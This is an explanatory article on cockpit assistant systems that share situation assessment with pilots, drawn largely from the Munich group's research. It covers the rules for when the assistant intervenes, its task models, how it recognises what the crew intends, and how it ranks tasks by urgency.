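# Assistant systems that share situation assessment and task allocation with a human operator

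## What is an assistant system that works alongside the operator?

An assistant system is a machine that helps people run an aircraft, a control room or a similar installation, and that pursues the same overall goal as they do. It makes its own assessment of the situation and directs the operator's attention to the most urgent task. When the operator has too much to do, it simplifies part of the work or takes it over. Some authors call it an associate system. Much of the work on such systems comes from aviation, particularly from a research group at the university of the German armed forces in Munich, which has studied them since around 1990 and flight-tested a first prototype in 1994.

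On its *Operator/Pilot Assistance* page, the group at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich describes the system as a "digital crew member" who holds back while the mission goes well and steps in only when necessary. The group contrasts this with a lane-change assistant in a car, which serves one function and has no information about what the journey is for. The digital crew member "knows" the goal only in the sense that engineers have written the goal, and the tasks that serve it, in a form that software can compare with the current situation.

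### The work system

The Munich group treats its assistants as part of a work system, a concept from ergonomics. Schulte, Meitinger and Onken (2008), in *Human factors in the guidance of uninhabited vehicles*, define a work system by its work objective, the overall result it exists to produce. They divide the system into those who pursue that objective (the "operating force") and everything they use to do so (the "operation-supporting means"), from hand tools to flight computers.

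The crew of a military transport helicopter, for example, may have orders to deliver troops safely to a landing zone. The order is the work objective, and it comes from a headquarters with its own work processes. The two pilots are the operators. Their means are the helicopter, its autopilot and its radios, and weather, terrain and fuel limit how they can use them. The control room of a nuclear power station has the same structure. The objective is to supply the required electricity without damaging the reactor, the operators are the shift crew, and their means include pumps, valves, alarm panels and automatic controllers. In both settings, the situation keeps changing whether or not the operators are ready.

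In the traditional arrangement, the operators are the only part of the system that pursues the whole objective. They decide what happens next and which machine to use. They can also change the objective, as when the helicopter crew finds the landing zone under fire and turns back. That takes authority, the right to decide or act without another's consent. Authority differs from the ability to act. An airliner's collision-avoidance system can calculate whether to climb or descend, but in its original form it only announces the result, and the pilot flies the manoeuvre. Responsibility, which differs from both, means having to answer for the result, as a captain does for the flight even while the autopilot steers.

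An operator's situation awareness, in the engineer Mica Endsley's widely used definition, means perceiving the relevant things in their surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting how they will develop in the near future. A pilot with good situation awareness reads the fuel gauge, realises that there is less fuel than planned, and foresees that the return leg is no longer possible. Situation assessment is the activity that leads to this awareness, and a machine can do a version of it. Mental workload is the demand that current tasks make on the operator's limited capacity to perceive, think and act.

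### What conventional automation leaves out

Conventional automation carries out a set subtask with no information about the overall objective. Onken's example is an autopilot that holds altitude. The pilot selects an altitude, and the autopilot measures how far the aircraft is from it and moves the controls until the difference is zero. If a mountain is in the way, an autopilot that is working correctly will fly into it, because it responds only to that difference. Only the pilot knows that the objective is to arrive safely.

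Something close to this happened at Toulouse in 1994, on a test flight of an Airbus A330. The crew engaged the autopilot shortly after take-off, with a target altitude of 2,000 feet, and then reduced one engine to idle to simulate a failure. The autopilot had calculated its levelling-off from a climb rate of 6,000 feet a minute, which the aircraft could reach with two engines, but with one at idle it could climb at only 2,000 feet a minute. The autopilot was in a mode that had no pitch limit, and it raised the nose past 31 degrees to keep to its calculated path. The pilots saw that something was wrong but could not work out what the autopilot was doing, and the captain disconnected it too late to recover.

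Designers have made flying safer by adding functions such as a terrain warning or a pitch limit. But each new function is one more thing for the crew to set, watch and understand, and the crew still has to do the hardest part of the job. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich group points out that conventional automation leaves people to perceive and understand the situation, decide, and plan what to do.

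Automation can lower the average workload and still raise it at the worst moment. To illustrate with invented figures, and on the crude assumption that demands add up, suppose that flying by hand takes 50 per cent of a crew's capacity for an hour, and that a late change of runway takes another 30 per cent for five minutes. The average load is 52.5 per cent and the peak is 80. Now give the crew a flight computer that cuts the routine load to 20 per cent. When the runway changes, they have to reprogram the computer and check the result, which takes 60 per cent in addition to the original 30. The average falls to 27.5 per cent, but the peak rises to 110, which is more than the crew can handle. The aviation psychologist Earl Wiener called such automation "clumsy", meaning that it helps most when the crew has little to do and adds work when they are already busy.

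Too little work also causes problems. An operator who mainly watches a reliable machine gradually stops following the process in detail. When the machine reaches its limit, the operator has to reassess the whole situation just when action is most urgent. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It often comes with misplaced trust, either as complacency (the operator checks the machine less often than the situation requires) or as automation bias (the operator accepts the machine's output instead of looking for other evidence).

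An incident near San Francisco in 1985 shows how quickly this can turn dangerous. A Boeing 747 was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet when its outermost right engine failed. The aircraft began to swing to one side, and the autopilot compensated by holding the left wing down, but gave the crew no clear sign of how much it was correcting. The pilots were busy with the falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to fly by hand, the correction stopped. The aircraft rolled to the right and dived to 9,500 feet before he regained control.

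Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process control, saw an irony in asking people to do this kind of monitoring. As *The ironies of human factors* (2024), by Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker, restates it, a company installs an automatic controller because it is more reliable or cheaper than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor whether it works. Hollnagel and Dekker also keep her definition of an irony as a solution that enlarges the problem.

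Schulte and colleagues describe the same problem as a vicious circle. When the operator fails to supervise a complex machine, designers add more automation. The operator then hands it authority over a larger task and has to supervise something even more complex. They offer no measurements to support this diagnosis, and it can be overstated, since automation has brought a large overall gain in safety despite accidents like the one at Toulouse. But it does explain why more of the same automation may not fix failures of supervision.

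### Delegating to a machine, or working beside one

Schulte and colleagues' solution is to put a machine on the operator's side of the work system. The machine needs what they call cognitive automation, which is software that works from explicit knowledge of the objectives, the tasks that could serve them and the current situation. Such software could detect that holding the selected altitude conflicts with arriving safely, if someone had given it the objective and the terrain data.

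A system with cognitive automation is not necessarily an assistant, because designers can build the same abilities into a subordinate. A crew might delegate the reconnaissance of an area to an unmanned aircraft and leave it to plan its own route, avoid threats and choose its sensors. The crew sets the task, and the aircraft carries it out under supervision. According to Schulte and colleagues, the supervisor and the supervised machine need not have the same goals, or even compatible ones. The crew therefore has to notice if the aircraft is still completing its search pattern when their wider objective requires it to be somewhere else.

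The operator and the assistant system cooperate towards the same overall result. They communicate in terms of tasks and intentions, whereas a pilot using an autopilot selects modes and enters values. If a new threat appears near a helicopter's route, a conventional route planner does nothing until the crew notices the threat and asks for a new route. An assistant system can detect that the route is no longer safe, recognise that the crew has not reacted, and alert them to the problem, following rules for intervention that Onken first set out in 1994.

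The nearest human comparison is the pair of pilots in an airliner. Schulte and colleagues also offer a more restrained one, the harbour pilot, who advises a ship's captain on the way to the dock but never touches the rudder. An assistant may therefore have full information about the objective but no power to operate anything. They also allow that an assistant might take over full authority if the human operator is incapacitated, although they want the human to have the final say on major decisions. These two positions are in tension, because the assistant would first have to decide that the operator is incapacitated.

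One work system can contain both cooperation and supervision. In manned-unmanned teaming, a crew in one aircraft directs several unmanned aircraft while flying its own. The crew and its onboard assistant cooperate, and together they supervise the unmanned aircraft, which can cooperate with each other by dividing up the search area. The word "teaming" covers all of these relationships, so it does not distinguish a machine that shares the crew's objective from one that only follows orders.

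The same structure can apply when the operator works at a desk. *Design of a Guided Missile Operator Assistant System for High-Tempo Intervention Support* (Kloss and Schulte, 2013) describes a control station for a short-range missile that its operator can reconfigure in flight, for instance because of a high risk of collateral damage. The assistant observes the operator's control actions, infers the most likely intention behind them, and compares the actions with a model of the task. If they do not match, it suggests a correction, which the operator accepts or declines. The assistant works on the operator's side, with the missile as the subordinate. The design was then at an early prototype stage.

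Schulte and colleagues define an autonomous system as a machine that replaces the operator entirely and also sets its own objectives. They reject such systems because the machine's objectives might harm people in ways that nobody foresaw, and because a machine outside human authority no longer serves anyone's work. The second reason is nearly true by definition, since nobody could count on such a machine to be useful, even if it happened to be. They conclude that even a machine able to run a whole mission should be a subordinate in a larger work system in which a human sets the objective. By their definition, most aircraft described as "autonomous" are semi-autonomous.

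### Where the word "co-agency" comes from

Researchers often call the cooperative arrangement co-agency. The term is prominent in cognitive systems engineering, a school of thought that Erik Hollnagel and David Woods set out in the early 1980s. Baxter, in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, traces the school largely to industrial control, especially nuclear power, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had shown how badly people and computer-based systems could fit together. Its basic unit is the "joint cognitive system", a person and a machine studied as one whole in terms of what they do together.

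According to a review by Bade (2008) in *Cognitive systems*, Hollnagel and Woods's 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems* characterises such a system by co-agency rather than interaction. Thinking in terms of co-agency shifts designers' attention from the interface between a separate person and machine to whether the two together keep control of the process. Hollnagel had earlier described humans and machines as "equal" partners (his quotation marks) in *Handbook of Cognitive Task Design*. He meant that analysts should describe both in the same terms, without treating people as machines or machines as people. This does not imply that the machine should have equal authority.

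On Baxter's account, a person using an artefact is already a joint cognitive system, so a pilot with a simple altitude hold would count, even though the altitude hold takes no initiative. The Munich group requires more of the machine. In the 2008 article, co-agency means that the machine works in close partnership with the operator, negotiates who does which task as the situation changes, and where necessary joins the operator in supervising other machines. Schulte and colleagues give no source for the word where they introduce it, so it is unclear whether they took it from Hollnagel and Woods. They also use it more loosely for a group of unmanned aircraft cooperating under human supervision.

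Usage has stayed loose since then. Kloss and Schulte's abstract has "human-automation cogency", evidently a misprint. The Munich group now uses the label "Human-Autonomy Teaming" on the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Human Automation Integration* page. *Systems-theoretic interdependence analysis in robot-assisted warehouse management* (Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues, 2023) uses "co-agency" for individual exchanges between two agents, such as a warehouse worker and a robot. The more demanding sense, in which person and machine both pursue the work objective and either can take the initiative, is the useful one for assistant systems.

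Hollnagel and Woods themselves doubted part of what this demanding sense requires. In a passage that Bade quotes, they argue that people adapt to one another so well because each person is, in effect, a model of the other. Machines are not good models of their users, they argue, so machines that adapt to their users will fail as a general remedy. An assistant that infers a pilot's intentions or workload depends on such a model. They allow an exception for well-understood and narrowly defined work. A cockpit, with its written procedures and trained crews, is closer to that than most workplaces, though a mission with unexpected threats fits the exception less well.

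## When should the assistant step in?

An assistant that works from an imperfect model of the operator will sometimes offer help that nobody needs, and sometimes stay silent when somebody needs it. Reiner Onken and Axel Schulte of the Munich group deal with this through a short set of rules that match the amount of help to the amount of trouble the operator is in. Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, restate the rules from a 2010 book. The assistant lets the crew do their job for as long as possible, with three exceptions:

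1. Attention rule: if the operator's attention is not on the objectively most important task, the assistant directs it there.
2. Simplification rule: if the operator still has too much to do, the assistant turns the situation into one that the operator can handle.
3. Adoption rule: if the operator is in principle unable to do the task, and failure would cost too much, the assistant adopts the task as a last resort.

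### How two rules became three

There were originally only two rules for when the assistant should step in. *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) bases CAMA (Crew Assistant Military Aircraft), a prototype for the crews of military transport aircraft, on these two rules. Lenz and Onken credit them to a German conference paper that Onken wrote in 1993, a year before the publication that the group later cited.

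The first requirement was that the crew should have the full picture of the flight situation, and that the system should guide their attention to the objectively most urgent task or sub-task. The second applied when the crew fully understood the situation but had too much to decide, plan or carry out. The system then had to change the situation automatically into one they could handle in the normal way.

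Brand and Schulte's later version requires the assistant to guide the crew's attention only when the crew is attending to something else, whereas the 2000 version made this a standing duty. Brand and Schulte also write "important" where Lenz and Onken wrote "urgent". Urgency and importance can differ, since a radio call may need an answer within ten seconds but matter very little, while a slow fuel leak matters a great deal but leaves twenty minutes to deal with it. The group's papers since 2000 use both words, so the change may not be deliberate, but an engineer has to decide which of the two the software will calculate.

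By 2008 the group had also made the simplification rule optional, applying it only if the assistant could reliably identify that the operator was overloaded. This is a sensible precaution, because an assistant that rearranges someone's work based on a wrong diagnosis creates a new problem.

The two requirements of 2000 set no limit on how the assistant could relieve the crew. To make an unmanageable situation manageable, it could show a clearer display or lower the landing gear without asking. In practice, CAMA issued warnings and proposed corrections, and in the simulator it moved the flight controls only at the pilot's request. The adoption rule explicitly allowed the assistant to act without being asked, under certain conditions. It also covers the case of an unconscious pilot, who cannot handle even a simplified task.

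The group has not always stated those conditions the same way. In Brand and Schulte's version, the operator must be unable to do the task and the consequences of failure must be too serious. In another of the group's versions, either condition is enough. This gives the assistant much more authority, since it would let the assistant take a task away from a capable pilot because the risk was too great.

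### Why the help starts small

Each step up leaves the operator less to do. After a hint, the operator still has to assess the problem, decide what to do and do it. A simplification leaves a smaller task, perhaps only a proposal to approve. After an adoption, the operator only has to take note of what the machine has done. Brand and Schulte want to keep the crew involved because of the out-of-the-loop problem, complacency and automation bias. If the machine corrects errors as soon as the crew makes them, the crew has less reason to check its own work.

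The order also limits the damage when the assistant is wrong. The crew can dismiss a mistaken hint with a glance at the display, but a mistaken adoption changes the state of the aircraft, which the crew then have to notice and reverse. Lenz and Onken expected pilots to sometimes depart from CAMA's proposals because of factors its designers had not considered. CAMA was to treat such a departure as new information and reassess the situation.

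The assistant stays silent by default because a crew who are already doing the right thing gain nothing from being told so. But when it is silent, the crew cannot tell whether it has checked the landing configuration and found it correct or has failed to detect a problem.

An assistant can reduce this ambiguity by keeping information on display without interrupting the operator. *Single-Seat Cockpit-Based Management of Multiple UCAVs Using On-Board Cognitive Agents* (Gangl, Lettl and Schulte, 2013) describes an assistant for a fighter pilot who works with a team of unmanned combat aircraft. Its displays continuously show which threats the team has suppressed and when the pilot's next sub-task is due. It warns the pilot only about problems in coordinating those sub-tasks.

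### Brand and Schulte's decision procedure

Brand and Schulte turned the rules into a procedure that software could run, and built it into a helicopter simulator in which a crew of two also directed unmanned reconnaissance aircraft. The procedure starts when the crew fails to do a planned task on time, when the assistant predicts that the coming tasks will overload them, or when there is a sudden event, such as a system failure or a threat to one of the unmanned aircraft.

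The assistant first identifies the task or tasks that caused the trigger, because it can do little if it knows only that workload is high. If it knows that the commander is planning a route while supervising a reconnaissance task, it has something specific to make easier.

The assistant then compares the task that would solve the problem with what the crew are doing, which it infers from their gaze, control inputs and speech. If they are already working on the problem and have the capacity for it, the assistant follows the basic rule of restraint and does not intervene. If they are not, it simulates their workload with the missing task added to their current tasks. When the total is manageable, it gives the crew a hint by showing a dialogue box on the cockpit displays and highlighting the related objects.

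When the total is too high, or the crew are already overloaded, pointing out another task will not help much, so the assistant simplifies the situation. It can add a button to the dialogue box and the control stick that carries out the proposed solution with a single press. Or it can raise the level of automation, for example by having the mission planner propose the next tasks without being asked.

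The last check allows the assistant to adopt the task only if the problem poses a high or extreme risk and the crew cannot handle it. A synthetic voice then announces the task, as a human colleague would, and the display adds it to a list of adopted tasks.

### A forgotten landing check

An invented case shows how the same omission can lead to all three kinds of help. A helicopter with retractable landing gear is approaching a landing site, and the pilot has not done the landing check, which includes lowering the gear. As a crude simplification, the demands of different tasks add up, and the pilot can manage at most 100 per cent.

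In the first version, the approach is calm and touchdown is three minutes away. Flying takes 50 per cent of the pilot's capacity and the check would take another 25, for a total of 75. The assistant displays a hint, and the pilot does the check himself. A landing with the gear up could destroy the helicopter, but the procedure ends before the question of risk because the pilot can do the check and only needs to know about it.

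In the second version, touchdown is again three minutes away, but the wind is gusting and headquarters has just moved the landing point. Flying now takes 85 per cent, and the check would bring the total to 110. The assistant offers a button on the control stick that sets the whole landing configuration. Pressing it takes 5 per cent, which brings the total to only 90, and the pilot still decides whether to press it. The assistant rates the risk as moderate because there is time to do the check later or break off the approach.

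The third version begins the same way, but the pilot has not noticed the button and touchdown is now 15 seconds away. Dust hides the ground and takes all his attention. The assistant rates the risk as extreme, lowers the gear and announces that it has done so.

Landing with the gear up would do the same damage in all three versions. The second and third end differently because the assistant's risk rating depends on the time left as well as the consequences. If the designers had based the rating on consequences alone, the assistant would have adopted the task in the second version too, with three minutes to spare.

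A case from Brand and Schulte's simulator trials illustrates the adoption rule. A pilot was taking off in a heavily loaded helicopter as enemy troops approached the landing zone, and he had to exceed the engines' continuous power limit to get airborne. He had not completed the after-take-off checklist, which also activates the helicopter's electronic warfare system. The assistant detected that he was flying the take-off and working out his position at the same time, classed this as a workload peak, and completed the checklist by switching the task to its fully automatic version. The pilot later rated the intervention 6 out of 7 for making him feel supported.

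The assistant took over without first trying a hint or a shortcut button, so the three stages are an order of preference, and the software can go directly to the one that fits. The case also only loosely matches the adoption rule, which requires that the pilot be "in principle" unable to do the task. This pilot could have run a checklist on any ordinary take-off but was too busy at that moment. Brand and Schulte's procedure treats being too busy as sufficient, which is reasonable when a threat is close, but it allows adoption far more often than the rule suggests.

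Simplification and adoption can also be hard to tell apart. In another of their cases, the commander forgot to send an unmanned aircraft to scout the next leg of the route. The assistant raised the planner's level of automation so that the planner proposed the missing task, which was a simplification. Because the matter was urgent, the assistant then accepted the proposal itself, and the commander no longer had a decision to make.

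### Is "objectively most urgent" objective?

The word "objectively" can only mean that the ranking of tasks does not depend on where the operator is looking. It still comes from the machine's sensors, its task model and its designers' assumptions, any of which may be wrong. In the take-off case, the pilot had earlier landed without lights because the area was under threat. If the task model had made no exception for threatened areas, the assistant would have treated the lights as forgotten and prompted him to turn them on, which could have revealed the helicopter to the enemy.

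CAMA partly addressed this problem by comparing the pilot's actions with a model of expected behaviour, which was based on handbooks, air traffic regulations and the individual pilot's habits. When the two differed, it tried to classify the difference as an error or a deliberate intention. If it detected an error, it warned the pilot and proposed a correction. If it detected an intention, it adapted its own plan to what the pilot was doing. This approach depends on correct classification, which is hardest when the pilot has an unusual but sound reason for acting differently.

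A good defence of hints is that the attention rule leaves the final judgement to the crew, who can look at the problem, find that the machine is wrong and carry on. This defence is much weaker for the later stages, which depend on the same ranking. The assistant reaches them only after it has classed the crew as too busy to deal with the problem, and they are then probably also too busy to check whether the machine is right.

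### Can the assistant wait too long?

An assistant that waits as long as possible before stepping in may leave the crew too little time to act on a hint, and perhaps leave itself too little time to take over.

Gangl and colleagues' assistant uses a time limit to decide when to step in. It warns the pilot about a coordination problem and takes over certain activities if the pilot has not dealt with the warning within a set period. Gangl and colleagues mention overload as one possible reason for the lack of response. The approach is simple and does not require measuring workload. But a pilot who disagrees with the warning may also do nothing, and the assistant would then be overriding a decision.

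A design pattern for stepwise error correction in such assistants works backwards from the moment damage would occur. The software estimates the longest the operator would need to notice the problem, understand it and act, and schedules these steps so that the last one finishes just in time. The assistant does nothing until the time when the operator must start has passed, then prompts only the next missing step.

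For the landing check, suppose that the gear takes 10 seconds to extend, and that the pilot needs up to 5 seconds to notice the omission, 5 to understand it and 10 to run the check as far as the gear lever. He therefore has to start 30 seconds before touchdown. If he has not noticed by then, the assistant alerts him. At 25 seconds it tells him what is wrong, and at 20 it proposes the action. The assistant can start lowering the gear almost instantly, so it can wait until just over 10 seconds before touchdown to do so itself. This leaves about 20 seconds for the whole escalation.

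The pattern therefore works only if the machine's deadline is later than the person's. It suits errors that someone can still repair, but not emergencies that leave no time for intermediate steps, where the machine has to act at once or not at all.

The pattern differs from Brand and Schulte's procedure mainly in that it increases help as time runs out, even for a pilot who has plenty of capacity and simply does not react. Their procedure selects help mainly by how much more the crew can take on. Read literally, it would give an unoccupied pilot only a hint, however close the ground was, unless the test of whether he can handle the task also accounts for the time left. In their trials, the assistant did extend the landing gear at the last moment before landing, so time evidently affected the decision somehow.

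An operator may also learn to wait for the takeover. If the assistant always lowers the gear, forgetting it no longer has any consequences, and the operator may lose the habit of checking. One suggested safeguard is a working agreement between operator and assistant that sets out in advance what the assistant will do as a deadline approaches. This prevents surprises, but it could also encourage waiting, because a predictable takeover is easier to rely on.

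### How costly is "too costly"?

The adoption rule also needs a threshold for cost, and the obvious way to calculate one gives a strange result. Let *p* be the probability that the crew will fail to do the task in time, *F* the cost of that failure, and *W* the cost of a takeover that turns out to have been unnecessary. Leaving the task to the crew has an expected cost of *pF*. If a takeover always succeeds, adopting the task has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*. Adoption is then the cheaper choice whenever

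*p* > *W* / (*W* + *F*).

If landing with the gear up is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary takeover, an assistant that simply minimised expected harm would take over the landing check whenever it estimated more than about a 0.1 per cent chance that the pilot would miss it.

Brand and Schulte's procedure avoids this because it checks ability before risk. As long as the crew can do the task, the machine does not take it over, however serious a failure would be. As a result, a capable crew will occasionally ignore a hint and fail. One argument for accepting these failures is that *W* is larger than it looks, because each unnecessary takeover may also make the crew a little less attentive on later flights. That effect is real enough to worry designers, but it is hard to quantify.

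Someone still has to decide where "high" risk begins, and the right answer depends on the mission. A crew evacuating wounded soldiers under fire may accept a danger to the helicopter that would be unacceptable on a training flight. If engineers fix the threshold in the software, they make part of that decision before anyone knows what the mission will be. A crew could set it themselves before take-off, as part of a working agreement, but they would still be choosing for a situation they had not yet seen.

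## How does the assistant work out which task is most urgent?

To follow the rules for stepping in, the assistant must be able to rank the operator's tasks as the situation changes. It has to work out which tasks the objective requires, which of them the operator is already doing, how much time remains for the rest, and how serious missing each one would be.

### From sensor data to action

Onken and his colleagues use the term "artificial cognitive unit" for a machine that reasons about its situation in this way. Its design follows a model of human behaviour by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, in which people handle routine work by skill and stored rules, and reason from their goals when the situation is unfamiliar. Brüggenwirth, Strenzke and colleagues built such a unit for unmanned aircraft at the same Munich institute, and in 2010 they described what it does at each step. An assistant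 can go through the same steps. Suppose a transport helicopter is flying to a landing zone when it receives a data-link report of a new missile site.

The software first interprets the data by matching them against concepts that engineers have defined. One of the Munich rules registers a "danger" whenever another aircraft is close. A similar rule for the helicopter would use the position of the missile site and the planned route to detect that the route passes within the missiles' range.

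The software then compares this picture with its goals. A goal is a condition that must hold, usually that some value stays within a set range, such as a distance of at least ten kilometres from any missile site. When a condition fails, the software starts planning. It has a list of possible actions, each with its required circumstances and its effects, and it tries combinations of them on its internal picture until one satisfies all the active goals. If it doesn't find one within a certain time, it reports failure.

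A successful plan becomes an agenda of tasks. Each task has a cue for starting it, which may be a clock time, and the agenda also records how the situation should change as the plan proceeds. An unmanned aircraft carries out the agenda itself, whereas an assistant mostly uses it to judge what the crew should be doing, and its own action may just be to display a message. If events depart from the expected course, the software plans again from the current situation or asks the operator for instructions.

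Engineers write the concepts, possible goals, actions and standard procedures into the software before the flight. During the flight, the software creates specific instances of them, such as a particular missile site, the goal it violates and a new route around it. The software can therefore handle a missile site in an unforeseen place, but it cannot recognize a kind of danger that nobody defined.

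Because planning takes time, the unit also stores ready-made procedures. If the situation exactly matches one, the software runs it at once and suspends planning until the procedure has finished. Pilots' emergency drills work similarly. Brüggenwirth and colleagues warn that exact matching assumes a closed and consistent world, so this part of the unit can behave as rigidly as conventional automation. They proposed adding a supervisor that would interrupt a procedure if its expected outcome conflicted with a higher goal.

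### The task model and the plan

An assistant for a crew needs the same kind of built-in knowledge about the crew's work. It gets this from a task model, a machine-readable description of everything the crew might have to do. *Kognitive und Workload-adaptive Unterstützung von Hubschrauberpiloten in Multi-UAV Missionen* (Honecker and Schulte, 2017) describes the model behind the Munich group's helicopter assistant. The model draws on simulator experiments and interviews with German military helicopter pilots.

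The model is a hierarchy with the mission objective at the top. Below it are mission tasks, such as scouting a route, which divide into smaller and smaller tasks for the pilots. For each pilot task, the model records how it relates to other tasks, what constrains it and how an observer could recognise it. It also records the task's demands on the pilot's attention, which the assistant uses to estimate workload. The model includes purely mental work, such as planning the mission or monitoring the engines.

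The plan lists, in order, the tasks this mission requires, drawn from the task model, which covers everything the crew might do. The assistant receives the objective over a data link, and its planner selects the mission tasks that lead to that objective and links them in space and time. An optimiser then adjusts the plan, for instance to reduce the threat to the helicopter. The planner accepts a plan that is good enough, because searching for the best one could take too long in flight. The crew can also change the plan, and the planner treats their changes as constraints on its own proposals.

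Brand and Schulte's assistant breaks each mission task into smaller ones, because a mission task is too coarse to compare with what a pilot is doing at a given second. For example, entering a helicopter operating area is one mission task but takes up eleven entries on the assistant's timeline, each with an expected duration. The assistant marks each entry complete when it detects that the crew has done it, and classifies a planned task as neglected if the crew has not done it in time.

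"In time", however, can mean by the planned time or by the latest acceptable time. Suppose the planner schedules the landing check for two minutes before touchdown, because the crew will probably have little to do then, although the check could wait until 30 seconds before touchdown. An assistant that counted the check as neglected after the planned time would prompt a pilot who had sensibly postponed it. The assistant therefore has to store the two times separately.

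### Recognising what the operator is doing

To tick off tasks and detect neglected ones, the assistant has to work out what the pilots are doing without asking them. Honecker and Schulte's system records button presses, movements of the flight controls, touches on the displays, speech, and where each pilot is looking. Each observation can count as evidence for or against a pilot doing a particular task.

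The system can register a button press almost without error, but movements of the control stick are harder to interpret because a pilot may need only tiny ones to hold the aircraft steady. Microphones pick up cockpit noise. Eye trackers are imprecise, but gaze is often the only outward sign of a mental task such as watching the engine instruments. The software therefore assigns a reliability to each observation, for example 90 per cent to the observation that the left pilot is looking at the airspeed indicator.

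It combines these observations using a simplified form of Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for reasoning from incomplete evidence. In the standard form, each piece of evidence divides a total of 1 between belief that the pilot is doing the task, belief that he is not, and ignorance. In an invented example, the pilot glances at the landing-gear indicator. This counts 0.5 towards the landing check and leaves 0.5 as ignorance, since pilots also look at that indicator for other reasons. He then presses a button on the checklist page, which counts 0.8 towards the check and leaves 0.2 as ignorance. Together, the two observations leave 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 as ignorance, and belief that he is doing the check rises to 0.9.

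Now the microphone picks up the pilot discussing the route. This counts 0.4 against the check and leaves 0.6 as ignorance. Multiplying these shares by the earlier ones gives 0.54 for the check, 0.04 against it and 0.06 as ignorance. The remaining 0.36 is contradiction, where one observation counts for the check and the other against it. The method discards this share and scales the rest to sum to 1, which gives about 0.84 for the check, 0.06 against it and 0.09 as ignorance. The assistant would probably conclude that the pilot is doing the check while talking about something else.

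Keeping ignorance separate is useful because a probability of 50 per cent could mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none. Honecker and Schulte point out that an assistant able to tell the difference can inform the pilots when it has too little information to advise them.

In 2017 the system could observe about 1,300 quantities in the cockpit. It used 440 of them to derive about 730 pieces of evidence, which let it recognise 85 of the 226 tasks in the model. For the other 141, a lack of evidence does not mean the pilot has neglected the task. The system can sometimes check the result instead, such as whether the gear is down, but it cannot detect that a pilot has silently thought through an alternative landing site.

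Pilots' mistakes also affect the evidence of which task they are doing. If a pilot forgets to set the frequency before making a radio call, one of the expected signs of that task is missing, even though he is trying to do it.

### A mistake or a change of plan?

CAMA was meant to distinguish a pilot's mistakes from deliberate changes of plan. To do this, an assistant needs information about what a pilot following the plan would do next and what other goals the pilot might have.

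CASSY (Cockpit Assistant System), the prototype that the Munich group flew in 1994, compared what the pilots did with a model of what they should do next. *Modelling of Pilot Behaviour Using Petri Nets* (Ruckdeschel and Onken, 1994) describes the part of that model that covers how airline pilots carry out a flight plan. A Petri net is a diagram of conditions and steps in which a step becomes possible only when all its conditions hold. For example, a pilot may extend the flaps once the aircraft has reached the right phase of the approach and slowed below the flaps' speed limit. The software moves markers through the diagram during the flight and so keeps an up-to-date set of the actions expected from a pilot who is following the plan.

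A mismatch with this model shows that something is unusual, but not why. To work out the reason, the CASSY researchers also needed knowledge about pilots' common intentions. Honecker and Schulte cite a 1994 dissertation in which Wittig used certainty factors to recognise these intentions. Certainty factors are numbers that set how much a rule raises or lowers confidence in a hypothesis. For instance, a turn away from the planned route might be evidence that the pilot intends to avoid bad weather if the radar shows a storm ahead, but evidence of an error if the sky is clear.

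The Pilot's Associate, a 1980s American military research programme for fighter cockpits, used a plan-goal graph. This network links each goal to the plans that could achieve it, and each plan to the smaller goals it requires, down to single actions. When the pilot acted, the software searched upwards from the action for a plan and a goal that would explain it.

Suppose a helicopter pilot descends into a valley when the plan is to cross the ridge. If the search leads to an active plan, such as keeping below radar coverage, the descent fits what the pilot is already trying to do. If it leads to a known goal that is not yet active, such as landing because of an engine problem, the pilot may have changed the plan. If the search finds no explanation, the descent may be a mistake, or there may be a good reason that nobody put in the graph.

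An action often fits several goals, so the software also needs a way to choose between them. A prototype in *Conceptual Design of Goal Understanding Systems* (1988) assigned probabilities to three competing goals and updated them during the flight. It started with how likely each goal was in the current phase of flight, then factored in the pilot's actions and the radar data. These probabilities let the assistant wait when two goals are about equally likely, since the pilot's next action may show which one is right.

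The estimate of the crew's intent can affect what the display shows as well as which warnings the crew receives. In *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, Miller describes the cockpit manager of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a later US Army project for attack and scout helicopters. The manager estimated the crew's intent, selected display pages, removed unneeded symbols from the map and allocated tasks. If a display manager acts on a wrong estimate, it may remove the information that would reveal the error to the crew.

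Drawing up all the plausible plans in advance is a lot of work, and real missions tend to depart from them. *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* (2023) notes that an assistant tied to a pre-defined plan can no longer help once unexpected changes make that plan obsolete, and proposes running a planner in reverse. For each goal the pilot might have, the software works out how a sensible pilot would reach it and compares the result with what the pilot is doing. It favours the goals for which the observed actions would be efficient steps.

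*FRICO* (Jamakatel, Morchedi and Kiam) applies a similar idea to pilots who fly alone. Its system combines sensor data into actions, then infers the intended plan from their sequence. These methods reduce the number of plans that engineers must write, but they still depend on a list of possible goals and a correct model of what each action does. They also assume that pilots act fairly efficiently, so they may infer the wrong destination when a tired pilot takes a poor route to the right one.

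### Time left minus time needed

Once the assistant has a list of unfinished tasks, it has to put them in order. In the early 1990s the engineer Ken Funk gave the pilot's side of this problem the name cockpit task management, meaning the work of starting, monitoring, prioritising and ending several tasks that compete for attention. The simplest measure of urgency for such tasks is slack:

slack = time left until the task is due − time needed to do it.

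A task with 30 seconds of slack can wait 30 seconds before it has to start. Honecker and Schulte mention a similar strategy, which orders problems by the latest time an intervention would still work.

In an invented example, the operator is replanning a route, which will take another 45 seconds and is due in two minutes. Meanwhile, a landing check takes 20 seconds and is due in 50, so it has 50 − 20 = 30 seconds of slack. A reply to a routine radio call takes 10 seconds and is due in 25, so it has 25 − 10 = 15 seconds of slack. For simplicity, the operator does one thing at a time and can pause the replanning without losing anything.

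If the operator spends 45 seconds finishing the replanning first, both other tasks will be late. By then the reply is already overdue, and the check needs 20 seconds but has only 5 left. Both tasks looked safe at the start because neither deadline had passed. Slack shows the problem earlier, because both tasks have less than 45 seconds of it.

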